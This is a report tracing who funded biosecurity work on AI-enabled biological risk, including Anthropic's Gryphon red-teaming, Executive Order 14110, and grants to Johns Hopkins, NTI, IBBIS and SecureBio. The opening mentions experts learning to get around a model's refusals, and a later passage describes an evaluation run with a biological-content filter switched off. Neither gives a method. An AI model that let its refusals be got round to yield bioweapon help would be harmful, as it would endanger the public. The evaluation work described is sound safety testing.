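In 2023 Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, a small American consultancy on biological risk, to test whether its Claude models could help someone make a biological weapon. Such testing, in which people try to get harmful output from a model, is called red-teaming. Anthropic reported that July that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over about six months questioning a model through a secure interface, without the monitoring and enforcement tools used on the public version. They learned to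 get around the model's refusals and judged whether its answers were accurate and useful. Anthropic also developed quantitative tests to measure later models.

Anthropic reported that its models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though not often in most of the areas studied. Larger models were more capable. The company concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious user more than the internet alone, and that this effect was probably small at the time but growing quickly. It also found that changes to training reduced harmful answers, and that filters could make it harder for an attacker to obtain the many pieces of information needed.

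Anthropic's project with Gryphon is probably the best case for crediting a developer. Anthropic wanted the work, paid for it, gave the experts access that outsiders couldn't have obtained on their own, and could change its models in response. The project didn't depend on an earlier philanthropic grant. The findings also reached people outside the company. Bloomberg later reported that Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's founder, had briefed White House officials in 2023 on how AI could help people make dangerous viruses.

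But Anthropic needed people who knew which questions to ask, and the expertise it bought from Gryphon came from years of earlier work, much of it for the US government. In 2014 the government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments (research that can make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly), and the National Institutes of Health then hired Gryphon to assess the risks and benefits of such work. The Johns Hopkins centre claims to have helped bring about the pause by driving public debate, though it would be a stretch to trace Anthropic's tests back to the centre.

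Developers have continued to buy or borrow outside expertise. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it used virology tasks developed with SecureBio and two commercial firms, including Deloitte, which had acquired Gryphon's business the year before. Anthropic itself then decided how to act on the results. It released the model under stricter security and deployment rules because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

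### Executive Order 14110

The most ambitious government attempt to act on AI-enabled biological risk was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It had four main provisions on biosecurity:

- Developers of the most powerful models had to report their safety tests to the government. The order set the general threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training, but only 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Until official testing guidance existed, the reports had to include any red-teaming on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain or use.
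- The Department of Homeland Security had to evaluate how people might misuse AI to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.
- The Department of Defense had to commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity.
- The White House science office had to write a framework for screening synthetic DNA orders, and agencies that funded life-science research had to make their grantees buy from suppliers that followed it.

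Only a government could have done the last of these. Nonprofits and DNA companies had encouraged voluntary screening for years, but the companies that screened bore a cost their competitors could avoid. The order used federal research money to give every supplier a commercial reason to screen. The science office published the framework in April 2024.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reporting by AI developers but never finished it. The National Academies study appeared anyway, in March 2025. The screening framework stayed in place for a few more months, until an executive order in May 2025 called for a new version. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen.

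Revoking the order removed the pressure on suppliers, which was the government's own contribution, but left the technical work intact. Companies could keep screening voluntarily, IBBIS kept developing its tool, and the new administration returned to much the same idea within six months. This is awkward for the argument from uptake, because if official adoption created the safeguard, revoking the order should have destroyed it.

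The order also depended on work by others. A group of DNA companies agreed on a common screening protocol in 2009, and the US health department issued voluntary guidance the following year. The National Institute of Standards and Technology signed an agreement with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a nonprofit, to develop technical standards under the order. Staff at RAND, a think tank, reportedly helped to draft parts of the order itself. But government also contributed early, through the federal advisory board's work on DNA screening.

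Governments are also funders. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Who We Are* lists eight US government bodies among the center's supporters, alongside Coefficient Giving, Sloan and others. Anthropic acted as both funder and developer when it hired Gryphon. If commissioning and paying for that project gives Anthropic a claim to have originated it, a philanthropy that commissions a particular evaluation has the same kind of claim. Anthropic has an additional claim because it controlled the model, which no philanthropy did.

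## Who paid for Johns Hopkins, NTI and IBBIS

A funder that supplies most of a group's budget for three years has a stronger claim to credit for the group's work than one that pays for a single workshop. Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins centre more than $50 million and NTI's biosecurity programme more than $25 million. No direct grant from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving to IBBIS is publicly known. Donors advised by Founders Pledge provided IBBIS's initial funding, and by 2026 it was asking for donations online.

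### Johns Hopkins

Open Philanthropy disclosed its grants to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant* reproduces Sentinel Bio's notice of another grant. Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security awarded $23.5 million CDC grant* reproduces the university's announcement of an award from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

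| Date | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $16 million over 3 years | General support, and an initiative on catastrophic risks from pandemics |
| September 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $20.2 million over 3 years | Biosecurity, catastrophic risks, and a programme for emerging leaders |
| Probably February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1.86 million | A new master's and PhD programme |
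| After February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $3.9 million over 3 years | Doctoral programme and scholarships |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $10 million over 3 years | Biosecurity |
| 2023 | CDC | $23.5 million over 5 years | Epidemic modelling and preparedness |
| By 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $468,201 in two grants | Funding for early-career professionals |
| November 2024 | An outside donor, on Sentinel Bio's advice | $1.076 million | General support |

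Open Philanthropy's grants in the table add up to about $52.4 million, not counting an earlier grant from October 2016 whose size is unclear.

Only the 2017 grant comes with enough detail to estimate its share of the centre's budget. Open Philanthropy expected it to raise the annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million. Spread evenly over three years, the grant was worth $5.3 million a year, or two-thirds of the new budget. Since the budget would grow by only $2.7 million, about half of the grant would replace existing income, and income from other sources would fall by half, to roughly $2.7 million.

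Open Philanthropy's rough plan for each year's money was as follows:

- About $1.5 million to free staff from projects they considered less important.
- About $1.3 million to replace part of the unrestricted money that the centre had received from UPMC, the Pittsburgh hospital group whose name it carried before it moved to Johns Hopkins.
- Between $1 million and $1.3 million for new staff, probably including analysts, a communications director, a grants manager and someone to look after the website.
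- Between $1.2 million and $1.5 million for the direct costs of projects.

About $2.8 million a year, half of the funding, went to freeing staff and replacing the UPMC money, and didn't make the centre any bigger.

Open Philanthropy wanted the centre to depend less on government funding. Senior staff were spending much of their time finding and managing government grants and contracts, which Open Philanthropy thought kept them from the projects they considered most important and made their policy advice less candid. Staff may well find it easier to criticise officials who don't pay their salaries. But the centre would then get two-thirds of its income from one philanthropic source, so it might be no less dependent on its funders than before.

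The centre planned to spend about a third of its total funding and staff time on global catastrophic risks, and the rest on general health security and preparedness. On a budget of $8 million, a third is about $2.7 million a year, or half the value of the grant. Open Philanthropy found this split reasonable because the systems that contain an ordinary epidemic can also stop one from becoming a catastrophe.

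Most of the money was unrestricted. Open Philanthropy had no detailed budget for it and planned to discuss particular projects with the centre as they came up, so it is hard to tell which reports the grant paid for. But almost everything the centre did in those three years probably relied on the grant to some extent, if only because it paid for people who worked across all the projects.

The 2019 grant was larger, at about $6.7 million a year. Open Philanthropy again wanted it to fund policy research and the continued growth of the centre's communications and advocacy. It revised the amount in July 2022, two months before the three-year grant ended, so the figure may include a late addition. If the centre's budget had stayed at $8 million, the grant would have covered more than four-fifths of it. The true share was probably lower, because the centre had been growing and the pandemic likely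 brought in other money. Tax filings don't help much in finding the share, because the centre is part of a university and doesn't file its own return.

About $6.2 million of Open Philanthropy's total went to degrees and scholarships. The $1.86 million grant, for example, covered four years each for four doctoral students and one year each for four master's students, plus faculty time to advise them and a junior administrator. That is $93,000 per year of study. Spending like this adds people to the field, but it takes years to affect any safeguard, and the students may end up working elsewhere.

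By 2023 the centre was getting more each year from the CDC than from Open Philanthropy's main grant, although Open Philanthropy had paid six years earlier to make it less reliant on government. The CDC award, the largest single award in the table, was worth $4.7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's main grant that year was worth about $3.3 million a year, half the rate of its 2019 grant.

The two sums aren't interchangeable, however, because the CDC award pays for a specific project, in which the centre works with state and local health departments and trains people to use modelling and data analysis in epidemics. It belongs to a national network that the CDC set up after COVID-19. The centre could hardly spend this money on AI policy, so the award doesn't restore the dependence that worried Open Philanthropy in 2017, at least for the centre's AI policy work.

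Open Philanthropy, which Yassif left for NTI, isn't the only funder whose staff have moved to a recipient. Caitlin Rivers, one of the two leaders of the CDC-funded project, was the founding associate director of the CDC's forecasting centre from August 2021 to June 2022. She then returned to Johns Hopkins, and the centre made the award the following year.

It is unclear from these grants who paid for the centre's work on AI, because no known grant to the centre has AI as its main stated purpose. The most likely sources are the flexible grants, which are Open Philanthropy's $10 million and the $1.076 million from the donor whom Sentinel Bio advised. Sentinel Bio planned to work closely with the centre on efforts to "safeguard advanced biotechnologies", which very likely include AI tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules. It also expected the money to help the centre inform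 senior decision-makers in the United States and abroad.

If that guess is right, Open Philanthropy paid for the AI work as part of funding the centre's work in general. There is also little sign that a bigger grant prompted the AI work, though one may have made more of it possible. The centre took up AI in 2023, when Open Philanthropy's main grant was worth half as much per year as it had been.

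### NTI's biosecurity programme

Open Philanthropy made at least seven grants to NTI's biosecurity programme between 2017 and 2023. Most of the details come from Open Philanthropy's own grant descriptions. Good Ventures also lists the November 2018 grant, and Longterm Wiki reproduces the December 2021 grant's description.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | $6 million over 3 years | The biosecurity programme | Open Philanthropy |
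| July 2018 | Unclear | An index of countries' readiness for outbreaks | NTI |
| November 2018 | $1.9 million over 3 years | Projects on global catastrophic biological risks | Good Ventures |
| February 2020 | $8 million over 3 years | The biosecurity programme | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2020 | $500,000 | COVID-19 work | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2021 | $1.25 million over 2 years | Global catastrophic biological risks | Longterm Wiki |
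| 2023 | $7.8 million over 3 years | Gene-synthesis safeguards, rules against biological weapons, and building the field | Open Philanthropy |

The six grants with known amounts total about $25.5 million. Longterm Wiki's *NTI* puts the total from Open Philanthropy at more than $29 million. If that is right, the July 2018 grant and any others missing from the table were together worth at least $3.5 million. This is only a rough check, because Longterm Wiki compiles information from other sources, but it suggests the table captures most of the money.

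Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to NTI mostly paid for growth, unlike its funding for Johns Hopkins that year. It expected NTI to spend about $2.1 million on staff, $2.65 million on direct project costs and $500,000 on overhead, with $750,000 left for new ideas. The staff money came to $700,000 a year, enough for a handful of people, some of whom NTI still had to hire. Open Philanthropy's main doubt was whether NTI could hire them in time to carry out everything it had planned.

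The purposes of the later grants changed with events and with the people at NTI. The November 2018 grant paid for Yassif's projects, which included international talks on reducing the danger from states. The May 2020 grant was for work on the pandemic, and NTI could use it for COVID Local, an online tool for local decision-makers, or to press for better preparedness and response in low-income countries. Jacob Trefethen, whom the OpenAI Foundation has since hired, was one of the two people who investigated the May 2020 grant.

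Several of these grants overlapped. If NTI spent each one evenly over its term, Open Philanthropy's support was about $5.3 million a year between February and October 2020, not counting the grants for COVID-19 and the outbreak index. It had fallen to about $3.3 million a year in 2022, and the 2023 grant was worth about $2.6 million a year. The real pattern was surely less regular, partly because Open Philanthropy changed the amount of the February 2020 grant twice, in August 2020 and January 2021. But Open Philanthropy's known support for NTI, like its known support for Johns Hopkins, was below its peak by the time AI became a major subject for either group.

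Both groups' main grants from 2023 were for three years, so they were due to end in 2026. No successor to either grant is publicly known. Coefficient Giving may have made or promised new grants without announcing them, so the funding has not necessarily stopped.

Open Philanthropy's share of the budget is harder to estimate for NTI's biosecurity programme than for Johns Hopkins, because the programme sits inside a larger organisation that also works on nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy expected the programme to get little general support from other funders, so it very likely supplied most of the flexible money for the first few years, though perhaps a much smaller share of the programme's total income. Founders Pledge also recommends the programme to donors, but it is unclear how much they have given as a result.

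Of these grants, the 2023 one has the clearest link to a safeguard, since its stated purpose includes efforts to "safeguard gene synthesis globally". Open Philanthropy had already helped pay for NTI's shared DNA-screening tool, presumably through the earlier, broader grants.

The 2023 grant also came when NTI was about to hand the tool over to IBBIS. NTI may have used part of its grant to prepare for the handover, or spent the money on other synthesis work, such as persuading governments to require screening. The grant's short description fits either use.

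It is unclear who pays for NTI's AIxBio Global Forum, which has produced a statement on biosecurity risks where AI and the life sciences overlap. None of the grants in the table mentions the forum. The most likely source is the 2023 grant, which covers the right years and has broad terms. Sentinel Bio's chief executive is a member of the forum, but that isn't evidence that Sentinel Bio pays for it.

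NTI has one recent grant specifically for AI, from OpenAI. In August 2026 OpenAI announced awards to 14 projects, chosen from more than 400 applications. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes NTI's project as a test of whether the law allows organisations in different countries to securely share information about what AI models can do in biology, the risks and the possible remedies. NTI will then design a basic system for sharing it. The projects last six months, and OpenAI expects to report results in 2027.

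Hayley Severance, who helps to run NTI's biosecurity programme, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to* that rules differ between jurisdictions and the confusion makes it harder to share information. She said the problem exists between laboratories as well as between countries. The project is meant to tell AI developers and biosecurity experts, before they meet, what they are allowed to discuss.

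OpenAI committed $1 million in total to the 14 projects and hasn't disclosed NTI's share. An equal split would give NTI about $71,000, less than 3% of the yearly value of Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant. OpenAI is also providing credits for using its models, which it says are worth up to $1 million across the 14 projects. Scientific American reported up to $1 million in credits for each project, probably misreading OpenAI's announcement. NTI plans to use its credits to tag information so that it can analyse more of it.

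OpenAI asked applicants to propose their own projects, so the company chose the broad theme and NTI chose the plan. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) describes the call for proposals as part of a wider policy document that OpenAI had released earlier in the year. The company published the awards under the heading of global affairs. The grant therefore seems to have come from the company's policy staff and to be separate from the OpenAI Foundation's biosecurity programme.

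### IBBIS

IBBIS has had far less money than the other two, and its finances are easier to follow because it has described them in public appeals. Two of these appeals, *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)* and *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*, are on Manifund. Its founding grant appears in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*.

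| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Donors whom Founders Pledge advised | $3 million | Launching the organisation |
| July 2025 | Sentinel Bio | $36,000, plus up to $175,000 to match industry contributions | Mainly the sequence consortium, policy and standards |
| May 2026 | Sentinel Bio | Unpublished | Mainly the sequence consortium, policy and standards |
| Every year | Members of the consortium | More than $100,000 | Membership fees |
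| 2026 | Donors on grantmaking.ai and Manifund | Unclear | Persuading companies to adopt the screening tool |

NTI incubated IBBIS before 2023, so Open Philanthropy's grants to NTI probably paid for some of that work. Open Philanthropy was therefore at most an indirect funder of IBBIS, and only in its early stages.

The $3 million is the fund's only advised grant listed for October 2023, and its purpose, "seed funding to launch the organization", fits IBBIS's account of its founding grant. In an advised grant, Founders Pledge staff find, assess and recommend the opportunity, and outside philanthropists pay through their own arrangements, so the money didn't come from Founders Pledge's own fund. Founders Pledge can therefore claim credit as the grantmaker that chose IBBIS. Public descriptions of the grant don't mention who supplied the money.

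Founders Pledge recommended IBBIS after its staff interviewed experts and policymakers and reviewed the group's approach. It counted two things in the group's favour: NTI had incubated it, and its head, Piers Millett, had a strong record that included serving as deputy head of the small United Nations unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. Millett had also written a paper on the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity with Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who later investigated several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Johns Hopkins and NTI. Open Philanthropy therefore very likely knew of IBBIS, and probably made no direct grant because it decided not to or because someone else had already paid.

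Founders Pledge sometimes does more than choose between plans. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* describes how staff identify something that ought to exist, find a team, help design the agenda and provide the first funding. The example it gives is a meeting on great powers and extreme risks at the US National Academy of Sciences, which Founders Pledge claims to have originated. It doesn't use IBBIS as an example, although IBBIS would be an obvious one if Founders Pledge had come up with the idea. This is weak evidence that the plan came from NTI, but it fits the other signs.

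The founding grant was meant to cover IBBIS's first three years, at an average of $1 million a year. Counted from October 2023, those years end in October 2026, which largely explains why IBBIS was making several appeals at once that year. The funding it lists for its sequence consortium fits this timing. For the first part of 2026, it lists core funding from Founders Pledge and a grant from Sentinel Bio, and for the rest of the year only Sentinel Bio and members' fees.

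Sentinel Bio has been the main source of new money, but it has mostly paid for standards and policy. Its July 2025 grant included an offer to match industry contributions to the consortium, up to $175,000. IBBIS had claimed more than 80% of that (over $140,000) when it wrote its appeal for the screening tool. Matching gives companies a reason to join, because their fees bring in extra money, and gives the funder some evidence that the standard's future users value it enough to pay.

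The consortium has more than 30 member organisations, including the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which represents DNA companies; the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers; and all the main providers of screening tools. DNA companies, and possibly AI developers, are helping to pay through their fees for the standard that will determine which orders get stopped.

Members' fees cover only a modest part of the consortium's cost. IBBIS is asking for between $162,500 and $539,800 for 2027. If fees add about $100,000, they would make up around 38% of the consortium's income on the smallest budget and 16% on the largest. Members can also be slow to pay, so IBBIS would like some extra money to cope with the delays.

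The consortium has enough money until the end of 2026 for two full-time research fellows and two moderators, one full-time and one part-time, who run the expert discussions and brief officials. IBBIS would like a third moderator, also part-time. It could spend up to $75,000 beyond the largest budget on paying experts to work on especially hard problems, such as how to recognise a dangerous sequence that someone has disguised. Its appeal on Manifund had not yet received a bid.

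At full speed, deciding which DNA sequences are dangerous would cost about a fifth of what Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant gave NTI each year. A single large funder could easily cover that, and Sentinel Bio's unpublished grant perhaps already covers part of it. But IBBIS's position shows that funders in this field don't automatically support the work closest to a working safeguard. The policy groups at Johns Hopkins and NTI received tens of millions of dollars over several years, while IBBIS, which maintains a free tool and a shared standard, was raising its budget for the next year on a donation site.

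The tool's funding is weaker than the consortium's, because Sentinel Bio's grants don't pay for developing the tool or getting companies to use it, apart from small amounts for overhead. IBBIS had four people working on the tool, some part-time and several of them fellows from other programmes, but nobody was working full-time on persuading companies to adopt it. IBBIS first asked for $100,000 to hire someone. After colleagues pointed out that this wouldn't cover travel or marketing, it raised the request and said it could use up to $265,000.

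IBBIS argued that it needed the money urgently because new rules were coming. It expected American screening requirements to take effect in October 2026, with a California law possible in January 2027 and European requirements likely soon after. Companies in China, India, South Korea and Brazil that sell to those markets would then have a reason to start screening. The technical lead who wrote the appeal estimated a roughly 15% chance that none of the three would be strict enough to motivate companies.

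Donors on grantmaking.ai, and then on Manifund, gave IBBIS enough to make the hire, but not enough for the full year it wanted. One of them described his donation as mainly a reward for IBBIS's past work. A reward can't have caused the work it pays for unless the people doing the work expected to be rewarded, so this is about as clear a case as possible of someone funding work without originating it.

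In a later update, IBBIS reported that the number of organisations considering, testing or using the tool had grown by 21.43% in a quarter, and that the share in China had risen from 10.71% to 17.65%. The smallest whole numbers that fit are a rise from 28 organisations to 34, with those in China doubling from three to six. The number of users grew by 25%, which could be a rise from just four to five. IBBIS attributed this growth partly to the low starting point.

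One new user, in Latin America, now screens every order automatically, and a large Chinese provider finished testing the tool within six weeks. Every organisation IBBIS singled out had met its staff in person at least once, so IBBIS now wants money for travel. Adoption takes a median of seven months from first contact, so many of the companies the new employee approaches won't decide until well into 2027.

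## Who paid for SecureBio and other evaluators

Open Philanthropy has given SecureBio at least six grants, worth about $9.5 million in total, but set aside only $55,550 of that for testing AI models. SecureBio also earns money from the companies whose models it tests, and in August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave it $17.2 million for its work on detecting outbreaks. IBBIS has no publicly known direct grant from Open Philanthropy.

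### The AI and Detection divisions

SecureBio's AI division writes its capability evaluations and runs them on new models, sometimes before release. The Detection division, whose long-running programme is the Nucleic Acid Observatory, looks for outbreaks using metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material of everything in a sample. The samples come from wastewater and nasal swabs. Staff don't have to decide in advance which pathogens to look for, which matters because someone could engineer a virus that isn't on the usual lists.

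The divisions have separate leaders and budgets but sometimes work together. In 2025 they built an AI tool that sorts the suspicious sequences Detection finds and passes the most worrying ones to human experts.

SecureBio's earlier funding is harder to sort in this way. SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio*, from January 2024, describes an organisation that aimed to delay engineered pandemics, detect them and defend people against them. "Delay" referred to SecureDNA, a free program for screening DNA orders, and "defend" to research on far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in occupied rooms. AI was a newer concern. SecureBio's 2023 tax return, which Intellispect reproduces, describes SecureDNA, the Nucleic Acid Observatory and far-UVC but doesn't mention AI.

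### Open Philanthropy's six grants

Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* describes the largest grant. Good Ventures describes three more in *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory*, *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* and *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard*. The dates of the first two grants below are inferred from later notices, which mention support in November 2022 and August 2023.

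| Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably November 2022 | $1,420,937 over 3 years | Research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology | Not specified |
| Probably August 2023 | $570,000 | A project on early warning of pathogens | Detection |
| November 2024 | $4 million over 3 years | General support | Not specified |
| February 2025 | $3.43 million | Nucleic Acid Observatory | Detection |
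| March 2025 | $37,000 | Measuring how groups of experts do on the Virology Capabilities Test | AI |
| March 2025 | $18,550 | A public dashboard of AI models' scores on biology tests | AI |

An older copy of Open Philanthropy's grants pages lists $340,000 for the early-warning project. This is almost certainly the same grant before a revision, because the project and its leader, Jeff Kaufman, are the same and Open Philanthropy notes that it updated the amount in October 2024. Adding the two figures would count the first $340,000 twice.

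Grantable's *Securebio Inc*, which draws on funders' tax filings, lists a third figure, a $507,000 payment for the project in 2024. Either someone swapped two digits, or the remaining $63,000 reached SecureBio at another time or by another route.

The two AI grants make up 0.6% of the total and came from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI, while the other four came from its biosecurity programme. Grants specifically for Detection add up to $4 million. SecureBio could have spent the remaining $5.4 million on either division or on its older projects. How much credit Open Philanthropy deserves for the AI tests depends mostly on how SecureBio used that money.

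### What the flexible money paid for

In their call with SoGive, which advises large donors, SecureBio's staff put the cost of the AI work at $700,000 for six months. This covered a team lead, a policy scientist, a research assistant, outside contractors and a few others. SecureBio was paying for it out of core funds, which it expected to last only until March or April 2024. The $700,000 figure comes from a conversation about fundraising and is probably rounded. At that rate, $55,550 would pay for about two weeks of this work.

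So general money did pay for AI testing, at least in this early period. But much of it wasn't Open Philanthropy's. The filings that Grantable compiles show six grants to SecureBio in 2023, worth about $3.5 million in all:

- Good Ventures paid $1.42 million, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.
- The Aphorism Foundation gave $1.16 million for general support.
- Founders Pledge gave $548,000, also for general support.
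- The Waking Up Foundation, Effective Ventures and Rethink Charity gave about $367,000 between them.

If the AI work drew on these grants in proportion to their size, Open Philanthropy paid for about 41% of it. The share may have been smaller, because the Aphorism Foundation and Founders Pledge put no conditions on their money, while the Good Ventures grant was for research on advanced biotechnology. Open Philanthropy seems to have agreed to that grant in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so whoever wrote its terms probably didn't have chatbot tests in mind.

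SecureBio also had more money than the spring deadline suggests. At the end of 2023 it held nearly $3.6 million in net assets that donors hadn't restricted, or about $2.7 million without its equipment. That was almost a year's spending for the whole organisation. It could have kept the AI team going past April by running down its reserves, at some risk to its other programmes. How long to continue was therefore partly SecureBio's decision, as was whether to start. Open Philanthropy and the other donors made the AI work possible, but as far as anyone can tell, they didn't ask for it.

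The tax returns don't show how much of the money went to AI. The 2023 return doesn't mention AI, but SecureBio may still have spent money on it, because American charities have to describe only their three largest programmes. The return also doesn't divide spending between programmes. It lists about $797,000 in payments to four software suppliers, more than a quarter of that year's spending, and most of this was probably for SecureDNA.

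Impala's *SECUREBIO INC* shows that SecureBio's donations rose 61% to $6.8 million in 2024, and that it took in $3.1 million more than it spent. Open Philanthropy's $4 million grant that November would explain this, since charities usually record an unconditional promise in full in the year the donor makes it. If SecureBio did so, its other donations in 2024 came to only about $2.8 million, a third less than its total for 2023, and Open Philanthropy supplied well over half of the year's donations.

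Spread over three years, the $4 million comes to $1.33 million a year, slightly less than the AI team cost at its early 2024 rate. The team could have used the whole grant but probably didn't, because general support also has to pay for management, rent and whatever Detection's own grants don't cover. Even if only a tenth of the money went to AI, that would be $400,000, seven times as much as the two AI grants.

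In their review of the AI team's 2025, Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio secured a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving. They say the grant allowed longer-term planning, more technical investment and hiring. The team tripled in size that year. They don't give the amount, so this may be the $4 million or a separate grant that Coefficient Giving hasn't announced.

Either way, Open Philanthropy and its successor have very likely contributed to AI testing mainly through a large grant that let SecureBio employ people for several years. Their total contribution is probably between several hundred thousand dollars and several million. The two small grants are the easiest to connect to specific work, but they are a poor measure of how much the funder mattered.

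Some of the cost of SecureBio's early work also fell outside its own accounts, because funders of the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, were helping to pay for it. In January 2024, SecureBio had one software engineer. The Center for AI Safety was leading the computing infrastructure and deployment for SecureBio's work on stopping models from gaining dangerous abilities, while SecureBio mostly contributed its understanding of biological risk.

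### When developers pay for their own evaluations

AI developers often pay SecureBio to evaluate their models, much as companies pay their auditors. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an evaluation and does other evaluations for free. It doesn't accept payment that depends on the results.

OpenAI covered the costs of SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-5.5. SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. It ran four question-and-answer tests, a set of 542 prompts that checks whether a model refuses the right requests, and two sets of agent tasks, in which the model uses software tools to carry out work in several steps. Three biologists with doctorates then spent about 22 hours questioning the model. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any of the human experts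 who had taken it.

Much of this evaluation consisted of running tests that SecureBio already had, including a 322-question virology test that the AI Safety Fund had helped pay for. OpenAI paid for an assessment of one model, but earlier funders had paid to develop the tests. That limits how much credit a developer can claim for commissioning such an evaluation.

The fees for particular evaluations aren't publicly known, but the tax returns give a rough idea of how important such payments have been, because charities report what they earn from their work separately from donations. SecureBio earned $18,529 from its work in 2023 and $326,249 in 2024. Its customers seem to have owed it all of the 2023 amount at the end of that year, since the same figure appears under money receivable, so it had probably only just started charging.

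The most likely source of this income is evaluations for AI developers. At the time, SecureBio was preparing slightly different tests for each of the leading companies, and it gave its screening software away. But the returns don't list the customers, and some of the money may have come from other work.

The 2024 sum was 4% of SecureBio's income. If all of it came from AI evaluations, and the AI work still cost about $1.4 million a year, customers paid for less than a quarter of that work. If the team scaled back after April 2024, as it had warned SoGive it might, customers paid for a larger share.

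Customers have probably become more important since then. In 2025 the AI team did several major projects with developers, including full assessments before release, checks on the quality of evaluations, and comparisons with human experts. It also earns income from work it has already done by licensing its tests to several developers. Mueller and Donoughe see this as a more durable way to pay for the team. It makes the team less dependent on grants, but it also means more of the team's income comes from the companies it assesses.

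Developers also pay indirectly, through the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum lists SecureBio as a grantee of the fund for a project on evaluating AI agents. According to Mueller and Donoughe, the forum gave SecureBio several grants in 2025 for research on agents, work on operational security and follow-ups to earlier pilot studies. No single developer is the customer for this kind of work, and the results can be useful to all of them. Some Anthropic employees also donate to SecureBio, which evaluates Anthropic's models.

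Governments are newer customers. SecureBio reported no government grants in 2023 or 2024, and its American and EU contracts came later. When Mueller and Donoughe describe the team's government work in 2025, they don't mention a contract with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models. The value of SecureBio's share of the EU contract isn't public, so it is hard to say whether governments now pay for more of the AI division's work than developers do.

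### The OpenAI Foundation's grant to Detection

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of the company OpenAI. Its $17.2 million grant is nearly twice Open Philanthropy's six grants combined, more than four times the Open Philanthropy money specifically for Detection, and more than twice SecureBio's total income for 2024. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO updates January 2025* (2025) reports that the observatory's public appeal in autumn 2024 raised $17,000, which is about a thousandth of the foundation's grant.

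Over a year, SecureBio plans to use the grant mainly to cut the time between collecting a sample and having a usable result from fourteen days to three, start collecting nasal swabs in three more cities, and raise its average output to 80 billion read pairs a week (a read pair is two short stretches of sequence from the ends of one DNA fragment). Some of the money will pay for testing whether the system misses any class of virus, and for people to look for gaps an attacker could exploit.

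Speed matters because an outbreak that spreads easily can grow a great deal in eleven days. SecureBio expects to save most of the time through better sample transport, automated lab work and faster data processing, with little new research. Coefficient Giving and others had already supported the work that showed this kind of detection was possible. The OpenAI Foundation is mostly paying for an existing system to run faster and on a larger scale.

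The planned increase in output is a clear case of work limited by a lack of money. SecureBio's laboratory already has the staff and machines to process more than 80 samples a week, but it has been running well below that because of the price of consumables, especially flow cells, the disposable parts in which a sequencing machine reads DNA. This comes from SecureBio's own announcement of the grant, but a specific claim about a known cost is more convincing than a general statement that a project needs funding.

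None of the grant can go to the AI division. SecureBio keeps the money in a separate account and charges only Detection's expenses to it. The OpenAI Foundation therefore can't cite this grant as funding for SecureBio's capability evaluations, even though AI is part of the reason for the grant. SecureBio argues that AI models are becoming more capable in biology, and that the world needs defences that don't depend on any one company's safeguards.

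A restriction like this applies only to the OpenAI Foundation's money. If Detection had been using some of SecureBio's general support, the new grant could free that support for AI work. There is no sign that this has happened, and separate budgets make it less likely. Detection may also need its other income after the year ends, because SecureBio says a system able to protect a whole country would cost far more.

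### RAND, Deloitte and Active Site

In January 2024, SoGive asked SecureBio's staff who would do the AI testing if SecureBio didn't exist. They named Gryphon Scientific and RAND as groups with similar projects, but thought SecureBio was unusual in concentrating on threats that spread exponentially, as a pandemic does. They also doubted that developers' own safety teams would adequately replace independent ones. SecureBio was judging its own competitors, but the short list suggests that few outside groups were doing this work at the time.

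RAND had much more philanthropic money for biosecurity than SecureBio did. In May 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $17 million for biosecurity policy, almost twice the total of its known grants to SecureBio over several years. Only part of that grant could have gone to testing models, because policy research covers a great deal else, so Open Philanthropy did not necessarily spend more on AI evaluations at RAND than at SecureBio. RAND is large and does much of its research for the US government, so it could probably have continued in some form without Open Philanthropy. SecureBio would have found that harder, since donations made up 93% of its income in 2024.

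Gryphon, which became part of Deloitte in 2024, worked mainly for paying customers such as Anthropic and the US government. Being part of Deloitte probably changes the team's financial position. A single AI developer's fees would be a very small part of Deloitte's income, although they could matter a lot to the small group that does the testing.

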